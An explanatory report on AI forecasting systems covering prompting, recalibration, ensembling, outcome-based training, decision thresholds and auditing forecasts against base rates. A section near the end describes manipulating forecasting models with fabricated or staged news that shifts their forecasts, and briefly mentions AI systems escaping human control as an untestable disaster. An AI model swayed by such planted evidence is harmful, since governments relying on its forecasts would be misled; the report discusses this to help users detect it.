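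The Bayesian prompt made forecasts significantly worse, apparently by making them more extreme in ways unrelated to the outcomes. Extra spread of that kind would worsen the Brier score by 0.250² − 0.185², or 0.028, close to the measured 0.030. Step-by-step reasoning also spread the forecasts out, but the score improved slightly, so some of that extra spread must have been related to the outcomes.

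A prompt can tell a model to use Bayes' rule, but the model still has to estimate the likelihood ratios itself. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, had a model estimate the likelihoods for an explicit Bayesian calculation, and the forecasts were less accurate than those from a model that revised its probability in its own way. Together with the near-perfect answers on Jhang's base-rate tables, this result suggests that the models' weakness is in judging the evidence rather than in doing the arithmetic.

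In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined their most promising prompts into longer ones and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt improved accuracy significantly, and the base-rate prompt combined with step-by-step reasoning had no effect. One prompt written by superforecasters, in which the model works through conditional odds, worsened the Brier score by 0.023.

These models had to recall or guess the base rates. Murphy gave a newer system the actual base rates for ForecastBench's dataset questions. This made almost no difference, because the system could already find better data by searching.

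### A prompt that worked until the tournament

*Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* describes how Wilson, at Metaculus, used a program to search for better prompts. The program wrote 25 prompts, tested them on 112 questions, and altered and combined the best five to make the next batch. After 100 prompts, Wilson tried the best prompts on 230 new questions. On his scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and the Metaculus crowd's forecasts score 38.8.

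The best new prompt raised GPT-4.1-nano's score from −6.4 to 11.7 and GPT-4.1's from 15.0 to 21.5. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 20.3 to 18.1 with the better of its two new prompts. The prompts developed for GPT-4.1 also made Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 worse, so they did not reflect a general principle of good forecasting.

Wilson scored the prompts against the crowd's forecasts, because the questions were still open. A prompt could therefore score best by making a model agree with the crowd, even where the crowd was wrong. In the autumn 2025 tournament, according to a follow-up Metaculus published in May 2026, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points per question with the optimized prompt and 4.71 with the standard one. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their names did poorly in both experiments, though Wilson warns against drawing strong conclusions from this.

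The standard prompt already told models to give extra weight to the status quo, so these experiments show only that such advice is hard to improve on, not that it is useless.

### Rescaling forecasts afterwards

The most common form of recalibration is Platt scaling, which adjusts a forecast's log-odds, written logit *p*:

logit *p*′ = *a* + *b* · logit *p*

Here *p* is the model's forecast and *p*′ is the corrected one. The developer fits *a* and *b* to past forecasts and their outcomes. Raising *a* raises every forecast. The correction makes forecasts more extreme if *b* is above 1 and less extreme if *b* is between 0 and 1.

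With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, recalibration changes a forecast of 20% to 11% (log-odds of −1.39 become −2.08) and a forecast of 70% to 78% (log-odds of 0.85 become 1.27).

As long as *b* is above 0, the correction keeps forecasts in the same order, so the chance that a Yes question ranks above a No question doesn't change. Platt scaling can make all departures from the base rate larger or smaller, but it can't separate true exceptions from false ones.

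Recalibration can weaken a justified departure from the base rate. With search, Qwen's forecasts in Lu and Zhang's test averaged 49%, although only 15% of the questions resolved Yes. Setting *b* = 1 and *a* = −1.7 turns 49% into 15%. It also turns 90% into 62%, even if the 90% rested on solid evidence for departing from the base rate.

The formula also has no built-in knowledge of the base rate. With *a* = 0 it stretches forecasts away from 50%, but a developer who thinks a model's departures are too small wants to stretch them away from the base rate. If the base rate is π, the right correction is

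logit *p*′ = logit π + *b* · (logit *p* − logit π)

This is Platt scaling with *a* = (1 − *b*) · logit π, so the right *a* depends on the base rate. With *b* = 1.5, a forecast of 24% should rise to 44% if the base rate is 5%, because the forecast is above it, but fall to 15% if the base rate is 50%, because the forecast is below it. A single *a* and *b* fitted to both kinds of question would give the wrong forecast for at least one of them.

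Murphy's hierarchical version deals with this by adding a separate offset for each source of questions, such as Polymarket or a stock-price series. The fitting method keeps these offsets small unless the data clearly support larger ones, so a few odd results from one source don't distort its correction. The correction can change the order of forecasts from different sources, but never the order of forecasts from the same source.

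Recalibration produces modest gains. When Kimi K2.5 was given market prices, ordinary Platt scaling raised its Brier Index by 0.72 points and the hierarchical version raised it by 0.98. Without the prices, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80. At an index of about 70, one point equals roughly 0.006 in Brier score. Murphy found no clear overall gain for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Metaculus reports a larger effect, with ordinary Platt scaling improving bots' yes-or-no forecasts from the first half of 2025 by an average of 0.016.

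### What successful bot makers do

A better harness can change which evidence the model sees and how it tracks that evidence, so it could in principle improve discrimination. In Murphy's system, the model keeps a short record of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions, and updates the record after every search. Murphy tested the system with and without this record in a backtest that included 200 market questions.

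On those questions, the record raised the Brier Index from 78.9 to 84.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 79.1 to 83.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.4. The models could see the market price, and submitting that price unchanged would have scored 81.5. About half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain therefore only recovered the accuracy it had lost by departing from the price. Murphy's full system scored 2.3 points above the price, but that difference could be luck.

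Tournament results also suggest that the harness around the model matters more than it used to. Metaculus enters simple bots that use one standard prompt. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best of these bots came second in the second quarter of 2025, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026.

Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* for autumn 2025 had 39 respondents, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners' bots, those that calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher (correlation 0.38, p = 0.032). Six of the top 15 bots did this, according to their makers, compared with one in the bottom half.

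Such a survey can't show that calculating base rates caused the higher scores. A developer careful enough to do it may also fix more bugs, pay for a better model and search more thoroughly. The survey asked about many practices, so a few should correlate with success by chance. Looking only at winners can also create misleading patterns. If a bot can win through either good base rates or good research, the winners with poor research will mostly have good base rates, even if the two are unrelated among all bots.

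The result didn't recur in *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, Metaculus's analysis of its spring 2026 survey, which reports a correlation of 0.02 between using explicit base rates and average score. It covers 41 bots, including some that won nothing, so it isn't an exact repeat. With so few bots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. Some developers may also have calculated base rates badly, which would hide the benefit of doing it well.

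None of the 33 practices and features in the spring analysis had a significant correlation after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlations included those for using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (0.42), checking similar questions or markets (0.34) and extracting information directly from web pages (0.33). Metaculus advises bot makers to work on research more than on reasoning. This advice fits Tao and colleagues' finding that forecasters lost more by missing public information than by misjudging what they had read.

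### Combining several forecasts

Many harnesses run a model several times, or run several models, and combine the results. For the Brier score, averaging has a guaranteed benefit:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three runs give 10%, 20% and 60%, so the average is 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the average has a squared error of 0.09, while the three runs have a mean squared error of 0.137. If it does happen, the figures are 0.49 and 0.537. Averaging reduces the error by 0.047 either way, because the reduction equals the variance of the forecasts, which doesn't depend on the outcome.

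Combining forecasts improves on a typical run, but the best run may do much better. Combining reduces the effect of one run's mistakes, but it also discards some of what only one run discovers. If the run that gave 60% was the only one to find a credible report of a break, averaging halves its warning, and taking the median of 20% removes it almost completely. If that run had instead believed a false rumour, the median would have prevented a mistaken departure from the base rate.

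A second model could read the explanations and decide whether an unusual forecast has a good reason behind it. Cassi's system does something like this, but Murphy found that a similar method did worse than a simple average.

Averaging models' forecasts can't remove errors that all the models share. Spiro's models had an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging five equally accurate forecasters with that correlation would reduce the error variance by only 18%, and the reduction could not exceed 23% however many were averaged. Adding a less accurate model that makes different mistakes can therefore help more than adding another copy of the best one.

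The forecasting company Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts and ended up with two from a model it had trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It seems to have chosen the combination using the same questions it used to measure accuracy, so the combination's advantage may be smaller on new questions.

### Capping extreme forecasts

Some harnesses also cap forecasts. Murphy's limits them to between 2% and 98%. In the autumn survey, capping had a 0.48 correlation with success among prize winners, stronger than that of base rates, but in spring the correlation was −0.03.

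Capping mainly protects a bot from scoring rules that penalize confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a bot's forecast is 0.1% and the cap raises it to 2%. Under Metaculus's logarithmic score, the cap lowers the bot's score by about 2 points if the event doesn't happen and raises it by 300 if it does. The cap improves the average score if events the bot puts at 0.1% happen more often than about once in 157 times, which would mean that those forecasts are much too low. Under the Brier score, the same cap improves the score by less than 0.04 when the event happens.

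A cap can also reduce the credit for correctly predicting a rare event. If a bot rightly gives a break a 99.5% chance and the cap lowers that to 98%, the bot loses 1.5 points.

The cap does more harm to people who use the forecasts as warnings. If the bot's estimate of the risk of an attack rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, that fifteenfold increase may justify a closer look, but with the cap the published forecast stays at 2%. If the attack then happens, the cap will have improved the bot's score but hidden the increase that could have warned users.

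### Training on outcomes

In reinforcement learning on resolved questions, a developer gives the model a question whose outcome is known, but only information from before the outcome. The model makes several attempts, and a program scores each probability against what happened. Training then makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely. Over thousands of questions, the model should learn which kinds of evidence deserve attention.

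Mantic describes two such projects on the website of Thinking Machines, whose training service it used. Mantic's system was one of two that beat all of the roughly 600 human forecasters in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. But in both projects, Mantic was testing its own models.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) describes the earlier project, in which Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", with the Brier score as the reward. The model received research that other AI agents had gathered. On a Metaculus test set, where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

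The training questions came from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the spring 2025 test. Mantic excluded the test questions from the training set, but the model could still have learned from related questions how events in those months turned out.

Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (November 2026) describes a more ambitious system, in which Mantic trained Inkling 2 Small to do its own research as well as make the forecast. Few good public questions were available, so Mantic had language models generate 45,000 from news reports. Most were about quantities, such as how many vessels Japan's foreign ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf. On 200 held-out questions from after 15 September 2026, the system was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast.

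Mantic also explains why a single outcome is a poor guide to a forecast's quality. In its simulation, an overconfident forecast scored better than a perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time, even though the calibrated forecast was clearly better on average. The problem is worse for rare events. If an event has a true probability of 5%, a forecast of 0.5% scores better than the correct forecast 95% of the time. In a batch of 20 such questions, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens and the forecast that is too low earns the higher reward on every question.

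To reduce this noise, Mantic mixes the score from the real outcome with a score against a reference forecast from several leading models. The second score measures how well the forecast would do on average if the reference were correct, so it is highest when the trained model copies the reference.

This makes the reward steadier but can teach the model to miss what the leading models miss. Suppose the two scores have equal weight, a break has a true probability of 90% and the reference forecast is 5%. The forecast with the highest expected reward is then 47.5%, halfway between them, so a model that recognised the break would be rewarded for moving towards the models that missed it.

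### Judgment or caution?

Most questions about sudden change resolve No, so a model could improve in training just by becoming more cautious. Over enough examples, the Brier score rewards accurate probabilities. But if 5 questions in 1,000 end in sudden change, Mantic's 10,000 questions would include only about 50 such cases, and these might range from coups to bank failures, with few warning signs in common. Learning to make lower forecasts in general is much easier, because they score better on nearly every question.

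Mantic's results suggest that its model learned more than that. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved Yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3 on the test, and no constant forecast could have scored more than about 23. The model scored far above that even before training. Its gain of 7.2 points from training could have come partly from a general change in confidence, which Platt scaling would have provided with less compute. Mantic doesn't compare the trained model with a recalibrated version of the original.

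A better sign is that training raised the score by only 3 points when the model had neither the research nor Mantic's forecasting tools. A model learning only to be cautious would probably have gained about as much without them as with them. The trained model therefore seems to have learned something about using evidence, although this doesn't show that it got better at recognising breaks.

Smaller projects suggest that such training has limits. According to its developer, the small forecasting model *Cournot Cold 1.7B* learned how confident to be as well as a larger version did, but was worse at learning which questions deserved confidence. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* reports that a trained bot did worse than simpler ones, and that it had learned to reason about research but not to find good research. This second result is weak evidence because the test had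 only 35 questions and also changed the harness.

Training a model on a single subject can give it more examples of breaks from the base rate. Lightning Rod's *Military Strikes Forecasting* describes a small model trained on news and resolved questions about military strikes. The company says the model's Brier score on new questions of the same kind was 10.6% lower than GPT-5.4's. It also reports better calibration, which could account for much of that improvement.

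Another way is to include more breaks in the training set than occur in reality and correct for the excess afterward. In the border dispute example, 5% of disputes end in war, and the right forecast after a troop build-up is 24%. If a developer trains a model on a set in which half the disputes end in war, the model should learn to forecast 86% after a build-up. Dividing the odds by 19 brings this back to 24%. This is Platt scaling with *b* = 1 and *a* = −2.94, and a uniform correction is exactly right here because the training set inflated the odds of every dispute by the same factor. But the developer still has to know how common wars will be when people use the model, and a regime change can make that figure wrong.

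## When to rely on AI forecasts in strategic and safety decisions

A government or company deciding whether to reinforce a border or delay the release of a risky AI model needs to know only whether the risk is high enough to justify acting. Only some forecasting errors change that decision.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the probability of the event, *p*, multiplied by L. The precaution is worth taking when that expected loss is greater than C, which means

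*p* > C/L

If reinforcing a border costs £5 million and would prevent £100 million of damage from a violent dispute, it is worthwhile when the chance of violence is above 5%. Suppose 3% of comparable disputes turn violent, but an AI system forecasts an 8% chance for this one. The expected loss without reinforcements is £3 million at the base rate and £8 million at the AI system's forecast, so the decision depends on whether the system was right to depart from the base rate.

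The government can act without being sure that the AI forecast is right. If the base rate is right, reinforcing wastes £2 million on average. If the AI forecast is right, failing to reinforce costs £3 million on average. Reinforcing is therefore the better choice if the government thinks the AI forecast has more than a 40% chance of being right.

A false exception wastes the £5 million spent on the precaution, while a missed break costs £95 million more than acting would have. A missed break is therefore 19 times as expensive, and the government can afford up to 19 false alarms for every attack it averts. If the precaution costs £80 million, the threshold for acting is 80% and a false exception is four times as expensive as a missed break. The threshold should also reflect side effects. A neighbour may mistake new troops at the border for preparations to attack, so a military response needs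 stronger evidence than an extra shift of border guards.

The Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 100% equally. If L is 1, the threshold equals C. When the event happens, a forecast of *p* fails to trigger the precaution at every threshold above *p*, and the avoidable loss, averaged over all thresholds, is (1 − *p*)²/2. When the event doesn't happen, the forecast triggers a needless precaution at every threshold below *p*, and the average avoidable loss is *p*²/2. Both averages are half the Brier score.

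A real user has one probability threshold for acting. If that threshold is 5%, a forecast of 80% when the right figure is 24% does no harm, because both figures lead to the same action. A forecast of 4% when the right figure is 9% adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, but it leads to the wrong decision, at an expected cost of £4 million.

More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery where AI support improved next-day sales forecasts and cut waste, but also lowered sales. This could be because running out of bread costs the bakery more than having some left over. If a loaf costs £1 to make and sells for £4, an unsold loaf loses £1 and a missed sale loses £3 in profit, so the baker should bake enough to meet demand on three days out of four. A baker who instead follows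 an accurate central forecast will throw away less bread but turn away more customers.

### Auditing a forecaster's departures

To find out whether an AI system's departures are sound, a user can record the base rate, the forecast and the stated reason for each question before the outcome is known. Once enough questions have resolved, the user fits

logit P(Yes) = logit(base rate) + β × departure

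β is the share of the forecast's departure from the base rate, measured in log-odds, that the outcomes justify. The table applies different values of β to the border dispute, where the base rate is 3% and the forecast is 8%.

| β | The forecaster's departures are | Corrected forecast | Reinforce at a 5% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Noise | 3.0% | No |
| 0.5 | Twice as large as they should be | 4.9% | No, narrowly |
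| 1 | The right size | 8.0% | Yes |
| 1.5 | Too timid | 12.7% | Yes |

A negative β means that the departures tend to go in the wrong direction.

Estimating β takes a lot of data. Suppose an AI system gives 5% on each of 100 questions where the base rate is 1%. About five of the events should happen if the system is right, and about one if the base rate is right. The chance of three or more happening is 88% if the system is right and 8% if the base rate is right. The exact count is more informative than whether it reaches three, because exactly three events favour the AI system by only 2.3 to 1, while five favour it by 62 to 1.

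A hundred forecasts are usually enough to distinguish a sound forecaster from a useless one, but often not from one whose departures are twice as large as they should be. In that case the true rate would be about 2.3%, and there would still be a 39% chance of three or more events. If the system is right, the margin of error on β is about ±0.54, and halving it takes four times as many forecasts. Smaller departures are harder to check. For departures from 3% to 8%, it takes about 200 forecasts to reduce the margin to ±0.5. These figures assume that the events are independent, and a hundred questions about one war may provide only as much information as a handful of independent ones.

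The forecasts needed for an audit are cheap. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that an AI system from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, produced in five minutes. At that price, 200 forecasts would cost about $1,600. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks to research one such question. The harder part of an audit is finding enough comparable questions and waiting for them to resolve.

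β may come out low, even for a forecaster that ranks cases well, if its probabilities are all too high by the same amount in log-odds, as can happen when it reads a lot of news. Adding a constant to the formula separates this overall bias from the forecaster's judgment of individual cases. β may also come out above 1 because the auditor's base rate is too low, as many people's base rates for AI progress were. A system that copies market prices will also pass the test, so the auditor should repeat it with the market price in place of the base rate.

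The auditor must choose the questions before knowing the outcomes, because someone who reviews only the wars that broke out will conclude that the most alarmist forecaster was the best.

Grouping forecasts by the stated reason for departing from the base rate may show that departures based on official orders are sound and those based on press speculation are noise. The stated reason doesn't have to be how the model arrived at its number, as long as it predicts when the number is reliable. Each group needs enough forecasts to be judged separately. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) warns that past competence doesn't guarantee future reliability, and recommends independent validation and continued monitoring for consequential decisions.

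### Rare events in simulated cities

Simulations can supply the rare events that real records lack. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran 15 cities in an open-source version of the computer game SimCity, paused them and gave 24 language models a written report on each. They then replayed each city 1,000 times from the same point. The share of replays in which an event occurred gave its true probability, which nobody can observe in the real world.

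On 940 questions with true probabilities of 5% or less, the true average was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. Anyone who took precautions whenever a forecast exceeded 5% would have taken many needless ones.

These figures probably exaggerate the fault. A forecaster who sees only a report can't identify every safe city, so some overestimation is inevitable on questions the researchers selected because the true probability was low. The researchers also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where possible. Sixteen of the 24 models still did better than a base rate taken from the other cities.

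### Forecasting what an action would do

Most precautions make a loss less likely without ruling it out. The decision then depends on two probabilities, *p*₀ if the government does nothing and *p*₁ if it acts, and acting is worthwhile when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × L > C

If reinforcements would cut the risk from 8% to 4%, they would save £4 million on average but cost £5 million. An ordinary forecast can also mislead by taking the government's response into account. Suppose the risk is 12% if the government does nothing, but the forecaster expects it to reinforce the border and so gives a forecast of 4%. If the government sees 4% and decides to do nothing, the risk becomes 12%.

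The government should therefore ask conditional questions, such as how likely an attack would be if it sent no troops. The answers can still mislead, because governments tend to reinforce borders when they already expect trouble. Attacks may therefore be more common after reinforcements than without them, even if reinforcements help. A conditional forecast can reflect that correlation, but the government needs to know the causal effect of sending troops. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* offers separate functions for correlational and causal questions, one for conditions outside the user's control and one for the user's own choices.

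Alexander describes how to approximate a causal forecast by conditioning on everything else that might matter and changing only the action. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, though he knows of no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the user leaves out a factor that affects both the action and the outcome.

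Alexander consulted experts in November 2026 who thought models were still behind top superforecasters. Models had done poorly on conditional questions in 2025, and the experts expected them to improve gradually. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a new benchmarking experiment.

Computer games are useful here because a researcher can replay the same game with one thing changed. According to Lee and colleagues, the American intelligence research agency IARPA proposed in 2017 to score forecasts about alternative histories this way. Lee and colleagues gave models a report on a game of FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete, and asked them to forecast later events. They then gave the models one true fact about what happened next and asked them to forecast again.

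When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, their revised forecasts were no more accurate than their original ones. Their typical error after learning the fact was about 34 points, while a forecaster who knew the true probability beforehand and ignored the fact would have had a typical error of about 12. So most of the models' error came from misjudging the game before they learned the fact, and only some of it from mishandling the fact.

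The models did better at forecasting an epidemic. Lee and colleagues simulated a disease in a population of 5,000 and asked the models how many people would catch it if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat standard epidemic equations applied to the same report the models were given. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also cautions that forecasts built on news and other text may be no more accurate than those of specialised models. Where a good specialised model exists, its output is a better starting point than a general base rate.

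The most encouraging results come from real policies. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the published plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. Random assignment removes the problem described above, so these comparisons test whether models can predict the effects of an action.

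GPT-6 Astra's median error on 862 effects from 21 papers was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for predicting no effect. Models also gave wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

Vivalt also reports the slope of actual effects against forecast effects, which is close to what β measures. The slopes were 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra. If Astra forecast one effect to be 0.10 larger than another, it was on average 0.086 larger, so the models overstated the differences only a little. But the models had the researchers' plans, which specified exactly who would receive what, and most of the effects were small. These slopes may not carry over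 to the choices a defence ministry faces, because policies such as nuclear deterrence can't be tested in randomised trials.

### When many users consult similar models

Alexander asked AI systems from two companies how likely the American rate of respiratory infections was to halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Spiro found that different companies' models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two AI systems is weaker evidence than it seems.

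Lee and colleagues asked 28 models to forecast measles cases in American states, using historical records from 1928 to 1962. The forecasts included a 75th percentile, the number of cases that the outcome should exceed only a quarter of the time. At 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded it 82% of the time on average. A health service that stocked enough medicine for the 75th percentile, expecting to run short in one season out of four, would have run short in more than four out of five. Consulting several models would not have revealed the problem, because all 28 set the 75th percentile too low.

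Shared errors also create a danger that average accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose twenty governments each use a forecaster that misses a certain kind of break 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, about two governments miss a given break and the other eighteen can warn them. If all twenty rely on the same model, there is a 10% chance that nobody is prepared. The average number of misses is two either way. A shared model can also give many governments the same false warning, and this error may reinforce itself, since a government that mobilises in response will take its neighbours' mobilisation as confirmation.

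### Planted news and hidden tilts

An audit relies on evidence meaning the same in future as it did in the past. Someone who knows that a government's model reads the news has a reason to manipulate the news, which could change what that evidence means. Fabricated articles moved the forecasts of the small models that Lu and Zhang tested, and Alexander mentions gamblers who threatened journalists to make them cover up information that would make the gamblers lose their bets.

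In the earlier example with a base rate of 5%, an army moving up to the border justified a forecast of 24%. If a hostile state stages or fakes troop movements so that reports of them appear in 30% of peaceful disputes instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2, and the correct forecast falls from 24% to 9.5%. A model that learned from the old record will keep forecasting 24%, and the audit will reveal the error only after a run of false alarms. Concealment also lowers the ratio to 2 if the army can hide two thirds of the advances that used to be visible before wars, so that the sign appears in 20% of wars instead of 60%.

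Because a forecast takes little compute, a user can rerun an important one several times, leaving out a different source each time. If the forecast no longer departs from the base rate when one outlet's articles are left out, someone should check that outlet's reporting. This method works less well against a false story that many outlets have repeated.

Harford raises the related worry that very powerful companies control the systems behind the forecasts, and that people often make predictions to shape the future. An audit would catch a company that tilted every forecast, but it would probably miss a company that tilted a single forecast on a question that mattered to it.

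### Disasters with no track record

*AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, names scarce data as one of the two main obstacles to AI forecasts of geopolitical events, because such events are rare and their triggers can be random. The problem is extreme for the worst disasters. If a system gives events a 0.1% chance, checking that the true chance isn't 0.02% would take about 5,000 resolved questions to reach the same confidence that 100 questions gave in distinguishing 5% from 1%. Nobody has that many resolved questions about engineered pandemics or AI systems that escape human control.

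A partial substitute is to test the forecaster on events that would come before a disaster, such as laboratory accidents or AI systems passing tests of dangerous abilities. These happen often enough to score its forecasts. A good record on them is a reason to take the system seriously, but it doesn't show how well the system forecasts the last step, from warning sign to catastrophe.

The exact probability may also not matter to the decision. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £10 billion, it is worth taking at any probability above a threshold of 0.01%. If one forecaster says 0.5% and another says 5%, the precaution is worth taking at either figure, so they don't need to settle who is right. More research into the forecast is worth paying for only when the threshold lies between credible estimates.

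Precautions that limit the damage from many kinds of disaster depend even less on any one forecast. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, argued on a panel that officials should often assume a disaster will happen and judge themselves by how much harm they avoid (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

### Keeping people involved

Many institutions will give AI forecasts to staff who form their own view. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how good and deliberately bad AI advice affects people's forecasts. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December.

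One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster and start from base rates. Another could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts. The table shows the groups' errors, scaled so that questions in different units are comparable. The median-based figures are less affected by wild guesses.

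| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error, without Bitcoin | Median-based error, six questions | Median-based error, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker chatbot | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Base-rate-neglecting assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant improved accuracy by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is surprising because the bad assistant's own forecast for the number of migrants was 471% too high, while the good one's was only 20% too high.

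The result depends heavily on one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin and answered far too low, so the bad assistant's habit of giving high numbers happened to help. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers decided to leave the question out after seeing the data, so the comparison without it is less secure.

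Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model may help people even when its forecasts are poor. But with the Bitcoin question excluded, the bad assistant nearly doubled the median-based error, from 0.15 to 0.28, while lowering the average error. It seems to have prevented wild guesses but made forecasts in the middle of the group less accurate. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether either assistant was better than none.

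*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a smaller and more recent pilot, suggests that much depends on how people use the AI. Its participants answered Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
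| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

In Ming's pilot, the people who used AI to check their guesses did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. This is a warning for offices where analysts reach a conclusion and then ask a chatbot to review it. But Ming sorted people into groups afterwards, by how they had worked, and two of the groups had only nine members. People had also worked in teams of three, so their results were not independent. The pilot justifies a larger experiment, but its evidence is too weak to base an office rule on.

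Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, argues that people still forecast better than AI systems where data are sparse and conditions are changing. It also says that AI systems struggle to choose the questions. In its trials, the systems assumed data that didn't exist, wrote ambiguous conditions for settling the answer and missed the political context. The first claim needs testing case by case, since a human forecaster has the same sparse data. The second is harder to dismiss, because even an accurate forecast doesn't help decision-makers if it answers the wrong question.

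Others value human involvement for reasons besides accuracy. Kayyem wants "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility before deployment decisions are made". Harford points out that making forecasts together forces experts and decision-makers to think a problem through, and cites research that found forecasting tournaments reduce political polarisation.

But people who are allowed to overrule a good forecast often make it worse, as most of the bail judges did. Schoenegger and colleagues also compare forecasting to chess. From about 1994 to 2004, a human partner could improve on a computer's play, but after that computers were much stronger than people. Human help with forecasts may be temporary too.

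These arguments concern different tasks. A minister can remain responsible for the decision, and analysts can choose the questions and estimate the costs, without anyone changing the AI's probability. If analysts do want to change it, their changes can be audited with the same formula, using the AI's forecast in place of the base rate and the analyst's change as the departure. An analyst whose β is near zero should not adjust the AI's forecast.

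### What institutions do now

In 2010 the American government funded a tournament to find the best ways of collecting and combining people's forecasts of world events, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). Alexander reports that Google DeepMind has used human superforecasters to predict the risks from one of its models.

Dstl, a British defence laboratory, already automates an earlier stage of the work. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, its system sorts more than 300,000 articles a month for signs of important new technology, and analysts judge the results. The share of articles that analysts find useful has risen from 1% to as much as 40%.

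That figure measures false alarms, not how many useful articles the system rejects. The system may reject an early sign of a real break if it looks unlike anything analysts have found useful before. Dstl could estimate the loss by having analysts read a random sample of the rejected articles. If the system rejects 290,000 articles a month and one in a thousand of them is useful, it discards 290 useful articles a month, and a sample of 3,000 would contain about three on average.
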